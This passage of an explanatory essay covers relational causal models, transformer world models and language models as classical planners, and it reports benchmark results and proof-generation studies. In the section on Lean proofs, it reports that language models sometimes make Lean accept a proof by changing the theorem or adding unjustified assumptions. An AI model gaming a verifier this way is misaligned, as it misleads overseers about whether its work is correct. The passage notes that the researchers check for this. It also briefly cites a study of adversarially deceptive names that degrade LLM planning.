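Where the source data determined the answer, the relational model's mean squared error was often about one hundredth that of the flat causal models and the REL-MLP variants. For car c2, the relational model trained on scene A gave better estimates than NCM-X and NCM-J trained on scene C itself. It often matched NCM\*, which had also trained on the target. REL-MLP + DEG did well on the third car, where observing a pedestrian cross happens to be as informative as making the pedestrian cross.

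The relational model failed to predict c1, the car with two signals, when trained only on scene A. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that no method could have succeeded with that data and graph. They construct a second model in which a car reverses its usual reaction whenever more than one of its signals shows "walk". This never happens in scene A. In scene C, both signals show "walk" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that c1 brakes when its pedestrians cross is 0.746 instead of 0.8. Training on scenes A and B together restored accuracy. The model also worked for cars with fewer signals or pedestrians than those it had trained on.

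Another experiment tested whether the algorithm can tell which questions the data can answer. The source had two cars, one behind the other, and the target had three. A hidden factor affected two attributes of each car, X and Y. The data could not determine the effect of a car's X on its own Y, and the lowest and highest answers correctly stayed far apart. The gap shrank almost to zero for the effect of one car's X on another car's Y, but this question was easy because the graph had no causal path from the first to the second, so the effect had to be zero. In a harder case, a hidden factor affected the treatment and the outcome, but an observed variable carried the whole effect between them. The mean squared error there was about 0.0008, or a typical error of three percentage points.

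### Larger scenes and wrong assumptions

The theorem applies to new scenes of any size, as long as their objects have familiar neighbourhoods. To check this, Ejaz and Bareinboim trained on scenes with 10 to 50 objects and tested on differently connected scenes with up to 75. The error stayed low and fell slightly between 10 and 20 objects, perhaps because every extra car is another example for the shared network. Training time grew moderately. The experiment shows that a model can scale to more cars, but no car had more than three signals and three pedestrians, so it doesn't test whether a model can handle cars with more signals.

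They also gave the model wrong graphs, again training on scene A and asking about car c2 in scene C. Leaving out the influence of signals on pedestrians did not increase the error, as expected, because the question fixes whether the pedestrians cross, so their mechanism is irrelevant. Leaving out the influence of signals on cars increased the error considerably. Letting every signal affect every car and pedestrian, and every pedestrian affect every car, also increased it, but by less. Even with these faulty graphs, the relational model was at least about as accurate as the flat models with a correct graph.

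The wrong aggregator can also make a model much less accurate, as happened when a model assumed that cars followed the majority but they really responded to the number of signals and pedestrians. The opposite mistake did little harm, since the majority can be worked out from the counts. Counts are therefore the safer choice when the modeller is unsure, but they make it harder to transfer knowledge. With counts, observing a car with one signal provides no evidence about how a car responds to two signals showing "walk", whereas with "some signal" it does.

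All of these tests used simulated scenes, and the program received the objects and relations without errors. At a real junction, a person or a vision system would first have to identify which pedestrians are in which car's path. The neural method also assumes that no hidden factor affects several objects, but fog can make every driver at a junction slower to brake. A relational SCM also takes the skeleton as given. If cautious drivers avoid busy crossings, then whether a pedestrian is in a car's path depends partly on the driver, and looking only at cars with pedestrians in their path can create misleading associations, as in the table of citing papers. Maier and colleagues dealt with this by making the existence of a relation a variable, which the relational SCM does not have.

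## Neural networks and language models as an alternative

The rules of a relational causal model, like those of a planning domain, are written in a formal language that a person can read and a program can check. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which may also work for many different problems. Large language models now solve planning problems that they could not solve a few years ago, which is new evidence on whether reuse requires an explicit language.

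### Where reusable structure could come from

Geffner proposes choosing a formal language with a known meaning and having the learner express what it finds in that language. He contrasts this with neural methods on Minigrid, a benchmark in which an agent on a grid follows instructions such as fetching a particular box and then opening a door. Those methods needed millions of trials and still sometimes failed. With a learned action schema, a researcher can say what the learner was supposed to find, check whether it found it, and explain why the result holds on a larger grid. A researcher cannot do any of this with only a network's 80% success rate. Geffner does not object to using neural networks to learn the schemas, as DIAS does.

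In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio look for the same reusable structure inside the network. An inductive bias is a preference for some hypotheses over others, built in before training. For example, a graph network that applies one small network to every object favours rules that treat all objects alike. Geffner quotes their hypothesis that systematic generalisation comes from "an efficient factorization of knowledge into recomposable pieces". This approach is attractive because a network can start from images without being given predicates, and its pieces need not match any vocabulary a person would choose.

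Geffner agrees with the aim but finds the notion of inductive bias too vague to guide research. One of Goyal and Bengio's architectures assumes that objects interact sparsely. Geffner objects that this informal idea doesn't define which interactions the network can represent, whereas the language of action schemas does. The objection doesn't apply to every architecture, because the bias of some can be stated exactly. The graph networks used as planning policies, for instance, can distinguish only what formulas with two variables and counting can distinguish.

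Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would build in much less. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to program in what they knew about the task, but the general methods of search and learning eventually did better with more computing power. By this argument, general methods will overtake a handwritten Delivery domain, but it is less clear that they will overtake STRIPS itself. The language contains nothing about packages or grids, and a planner that uses it is a general search program that benefits from faster computers. But STRIPS does assume that the world consists of distinct objects and that each action changes a few facts about them, and even the agent that occupies two cells does not fit that assumption well.

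In 2021, Geffner wrote that deep learning and deep reinforcement learning "struggle with structural generalization". The best language models no longer do so on planning benchmarks, as the results below show. In slides from August 2026, Bonet and Geffner still list out-of-distribution generalisation and systematic reasoning among the limitations of deep learning, and say that existing reinforcement learning methods do not work well on classical planning. This claim concerns networks that have to learn how a world works by acting in it, whereas in most tests of language models the prompt already contains the action schemas.

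### Transformers trained on action sequences

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns by predicting the next item in a sequence. To do this well, it may have to form some internal model of whatever produced the sequence. Studies of transformers trained on records of board games found that the networks track the board to some extent, but according to later work these internal states were not accurate enough for planning.

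In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) tested this on a problem where they could check the answers exactly. Their sequences are action traces from a propositional STRIPS domain. Each ground action, such as stacking block A on block B, is a single symbol, and eight blocks give 128 of them. The network has to predict whether each action in a trace was possible at that point, without seeing the states in between.

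Whether a precondition is true at some point depends on the last earlier action that changed it, so the network has to find the most recent relevant action. A transformer looks back through a sequence by means of attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier position. Standard attention spreads its weight over all of them and relies on position encodings, numbers that mark each item's place in the sequence. Núñez-Molina and colleagues replaced this with stick-breaking attention, which needs no position encodings. If S(i, j) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant action j is to a later action i, the weight of j is

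S(i, j) · (1 − S(i, j+1)) · … · (1 − S(i, i−1))

For example, the network may have to predict whether a second drop(p1, c1) is possible after the Delivery trace pick(p1, c2), move(c2, c1), drop(p1, c1). The precondition is hold(p1), so ideally the pick and the first drop, which affect hold(p1), score 1 and the move scores 0. The first drop gets a weight of 1 because nothing relevant comes after it. The pick gets 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 1) = 0. Only the first drop counts, and since it made hold(p1) false, the second drop is impossible.

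The researchers trained each network on 100,000 traces with up to 50 domain actions and tested it on traces with up to 200. In the Maze domain, the limits were 200 and 400. A trace counted as correct only if the network was right about every action in it. The table shows the share of correct test traces for the larger version of each domain.

| Domain | Stick-breaking, no position encodings | Standard, sinusoidal encodings | Standard, rotary encodings |
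|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.998 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Ferry | 0.999 | 0.258 | 0.530 |
| Sliding tiles | 0.997 | 0.253 | 0.402 |
| Maze | 0.958 | 0.510 | 0.578 |
| Logistics | 0.987 | 0.281 | 0.412 |

All three networks scored at least 0.994 on the training traces. Trace lengths were spread evenly up to the limit, so about a quarter of the test traces, or about half in Maze, were no longer than the longest training traces. In the middle column, the network with sinusoidal encodings scored close to 0.25 in four domains and 0.51 in Maze, as we would expect if it handled lengths within the training range and almost nothing else.

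Stick-breaking attention is an inductive bias in Goyal and Bengio's sense, and it fixed this failure without an explicit STRIPS model. Núñez-Molina and colleagues also tried a stronger bias, a transformer with one attention head per atom whose parameters directly represent preconditions and effects, but it did worse. In theory it can represent every propositional STRIPS domain. But in the large Blocksworld with freely varying initial states, it averaged only 0.544 on the training traces and 0.286 on the test traces, and it made no progress in the large Maze. They suspect that its parameters are harder to find by gradient descent.

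### Reading a STRIPS model out of a network

A network that only recognises possible actions can't be handed to a planner, which needs preconditions, effects and a way to state goals. Núñez-Molina and colleagues obtain these by adding artificial actions to the traces:

1. For each atom p, add an action init-p, which makes p true, and an action test-p, which has p as its precondition and changes nothing.
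2. Start each training trace by setting up the initial state with init actions, and end it with all the test actions, each labelled possible or impossible. The network learns to predict these labels too.
3. After training, stop each trace after every action and ask the network which test actions would be possible. The answers give the complete state at that point.
4. Treat an atom as a precondition of an action if it was true in at least 95% of the action's uses, and treat the most frequent change to each atom as the action's effect on it.

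For stacking A on B, this gives the preconditions that B is clear and the hand holds A, and the correct effects. Because the action's name contains the names of the blocks, the researchers could replace A and B with variables and get an ordinary schema.

Using models extracted from a stick-breaking network, a standard planner then solved every new problem in four domains and 98% in Maze. The standard transformers had failed on most of the test traces, but they gave equally good models from short traces. With long traces, they misjudged the states, and the planner solved almost no problems in most domains with the resulting models.

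A STRIPS model extracted from a network can handle plans of any length, even if the network itself, with the same weights, cannot follow 200 actions. A STRIPS action does not depend on the length of the trace, so the network's difficulty with long sequences does not carry over to the model, and taking a majority over many traces removes scattered errors. For the stick-breaking network, which was already accurate on long traces, the explicit model added the ability to plan but little accuracy.

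The experiment does not show that a transformer can invent a vocabulary, because the test actions supply the atoms. The models are also propositional until someone adds the variables, and a ninth block would introduce actions that the network has never seen. SIFT invents its predicates, but it would be infeasible on this input because its running time grows exponentially with the number of schemas, and each of the 128 actions would be a separate schema.

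### Language models as planners

A pretrained language model can read the PDDL files and write a plan without training on the particular domain. Early results were poor. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated to include models from 2026, tested newer models on 360 newly generated problems. These cover eight domains from the 2023 competition for learning planners and include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The prompt contained the domain, the instance, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and a validator checked each plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

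In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. This makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
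| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on these problems than DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 planning competition. It was strongest in domains where the same few steps repeat. It solved all 45 Spanner problems and 44 of 45 in Childsnack, compared with at most 38 and 31 for the planners. In Rovers it solved 16 problems while LAMA solved 34, and it also did worse than the planners in Sokoban and Miconic.

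Long plans require a very low error rate per step. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would need to get 99.93% of steps right to have an even chance of writing a correct 1,000-step plan. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan in Miconic. But the language models need far more computing resources than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

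*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) also examines plan length. Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig out particular blocks from different towers and stack them. LAMA stopped finding plans at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini still found some with more than 100. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, and a simple method gives the shortest plan, which is to uncover each goal block in turn and put it on the stack. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's plans as following the optimal length, although by another of their counts Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of these problems and an optimal one for only 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that the simple method was no longer optimal, the share of optimal plans fell to 10% and the valid plans were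 typically 25 to 35% too long.

### What the names contribute

The drop in the last column of Corrêa and colleagues' results measures how much each model relies on the meaning of words. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems with random names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar domain despite the random names. It identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Recognition can't explain most of its success, because in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems, out of 141, than with the original names.

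Weaker models lose more when names are replaced. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested the older open model Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 small Blocksworld problems while replacing more and more predicate and action names with meaningless tokens. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) found that deliberately deceptive names can reduce even a strong model's planning success by more than 70%.

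A planner that ignores names is reliable, but it loses the information they carry. Both a person and a language model can infer a lot about a schema from the name "drive". This helps when the description is incomplete or when somebody describes the domain they want in ordinary English, but it does harm when the schema differs from what its name suggests.

### One program for a whole domain

A language model that writes plans has to solve each instance from scratch, and it can make new errors each time. It can instead write a program that takes any instance of a domain and returns a plan. Such a program is a general policy, written with the loops and conditions of a programming language instead of features and rules.

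*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) produces such programs by a process modelled on evolution. The system keeps a population of ten Python programs. It runs each one on five to ten training problems and scores it by the average length of its plans, with a large penalty for every problem it fails to solve. It then picks a few programs, favouring those with good scores. It gives these to the language model GPT-4o, along with their scores or error messages and the PDDL domain, and asks for a new program that combines their best ideas. Once it has ten new programs, the system keeps the best ten of the twenty. It repeats this process for ten generations.

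They tested the final programs on 30 new problems in each of eight domains, two of which they invented so that GPT-4o could not have seen them in training. A method's score on a problem is the length of the best known plan divided by the length of its own, or zero if it finds none. The programs solved every problem and scored 0.91 on average. LAMA with 30 minutes per problem scored 0.93, and programs that GPT-4o wrote with simple step-by-step prompting scored 0.64. In an invented domain about research projects, the evolved program scored 0.71 and LAMA scored 1.00.

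Writing a program took about 11 minutes and cost $1.82 on average, and the program needed about half a second per problem. The time saved over LAMA makes up for the writing time after two problems in the domain where LAMA is slowest and after 355 in the one where it is fastest.

The method failed completely in two cases. When Murray and colleagues replaced the names in the PDDL with generic ones such as "action1", it produced no working programs in any domain. GPT-4o is much weaker than the models in Corrêa and colleagues' table, so newer models might do better. In Sokoban, the language model's attempt at a search algorithm solved no problems, while an ordinary planner solved most of them.

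The proofs of Stein and colleagues can show that a program works on every instance that meets the stated constraints, which tests on 30 problems can't do. They start from the strategies of an earlier paper, *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), in which a language model writes a strategy in pseudocode, tests it by writing plans for a few problems, revises it in response to errors and only then turns it into Python. The Python programs solved all test problems in 14 domains.

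A converter with no neural component translates the PDDL schemas into Lean, where the proofs are written. Each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false for given objects, and each schema becomes a precondition function and an effect function. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a working strategy program for all 13 domains. For seven of them, it also produced the whole proof within four attempts. For the other six, its output described the proof as too complex to write at once. The researchers then had it write an outline of smaller statements and prove these one by one, which worked for five of the six. Generating the program and proof took from 9 minutes for a simple packing domain to 54 minutes for Rovers.

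Transport is the exception. Its program solved every easy and medium test problem, but GPT-5.6-Sol could not prove it correct. Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a proof by changing the theorem or adding an unjustified assumption, so the researchers check the theorem's exact wording, the assumptions behind it and the whole finished file.

Earlier automatic proofs covered only simple cases, such as clearing one block or Logistics with a single vehicle. The new result still relies on people. A user has to write the constraints and the properties that hold in every reachable state, and people had already proved the original strategies correct by hand for every domain except Rovers. The paper doesn't compare the method with any other.

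### World models as code

A language model can also write the description of the world. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs*, a 2025 test of twenty models, found that some could write the missing actions of a PDDL domain. Other systems translate a problem from English into PDDL and pass it to a planner, but Murray and colleagues note that an expert often has to check the translation.

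Some systems have a language model write a function in a general programming language, rather than PDDL, that computes the states reachable from a given state, and then use an ordinary search algorithm. In WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, an agent explores an environment while a language model writes and revises a Python program that explains the agent's observations. A planner uses the program to choose actions, and the agent can adapt to a related environment by editing the code.

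Code can express what STRIPS learners miss. The two-cell agent moves right by a rule that neither SYNTH nor DIAS could learn, but in Python it takes a few lines:

```
def move_right(green, right):
    if all(c in right for c in green):
        return {right[c] for c in green}
    return green
```

Here `green` is the set of cells the agent occupies, and `right` gives each cell's right-hand neighbour, if it has one. The function works for an agent of any shape on a grid of any size because its variable `c` ranges over cells, as a schema's variables do.

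This freedom makes search harder to guide, because Bonet and Geffner's additive heuristic needs lists of preconditions and added atoms, which a program can't in general extract from arbitrary code. A planner can run the function to see what an action does, but this gives it no estimate of the distance to the goal. The space of possible programs is also far larger than the space of STRIPS domains, so the Occam bound gives a much weaker guarantee. In practice, a language model considers only a tiny part of that space, because its training on code written by people biases it strongly towards familiar programs. Nobody has written down this bias as a set of hypotheses.

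### Replacing compact languages or using them

In nearly all of these tests, the language model's prompt included the PDDL domain, which a classical planner also receives. The results therefore show that a neural network can do the planner's job of finding a plan, but they are weaker evidence about whether the network needs the description. In one variant of GenePlan, GPT-4o first summarised the domain in ordinary English and then worked from the summary alone. The resulting programs did slightly better than those written from PDDL in two easy domains, Ferry and newspaper delivery. But they solved no problems in a domain about lifts in several buildings, against 100% with PDDL, and in the research domain the score fell from 0.71 to 0.29. Murray and colleagues conclude that an incomplete description can greatly reduce plan quality.

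The formal language is also used outside the network. The plan validator applies the meaning of the schemas, and the theorem that GPT-5.6-Sol has to prove depends on it too. Debnath and colleagues found another example. They trained a network to predict the length of a problem's shortest plan and tested it on domains that were new to it. Its ranking of the problems had an average correlation of 0.40 with the true ranking. The additive heuristic, which needs no training because it works from the schemas' meaning, reached 0.93, and a language model with no special training reached 0.83. All the problems were small, with plans of at most twelve steps.

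Someone who expects networks to replace formal languages can reply that the performance gap between ordinary and random names is closing, and that language models learned PDDL from text, with no built-in knowledge of it. This fits Sutton's argument well, but it also fits Geffner's, since the models learned a language that people designed for reuse.

Two kinds of experiment could help to separate the readings. One is to change a single rule in a familiar domain. For example, a version of Delivery with random names could allow the agent to drop a package only in a cell with no other packages. A model that applies the schemas would adjust its plans, whereas one that identifies Delivery and reproduces the usual strategy would put every package in the same cell, and the validator would reject the plan. Renaming alone doesn't test this, because the usual strategy is still correct. The four domains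 that Gemini identified under random names would be a good place to start.

The other experiment would take the description away. Two copies of the same language model would receive only traces from a few small instances of an invented domain. The first would predict or plan directly from the traces, while the second would write schemas or code and then plan with those. Both would be tested on instances with more and more objects. Núñez-Molina and colleagues' comparison comes closest to this, but it used the same objects in training and testing. If the first copy performed as well as the second as the instances grew, generalisation would not need the explicit description, and only checking and proof would still require it. If the first copy fell further and further behind, that would mean that writing the rules down is part of how the model generalises.
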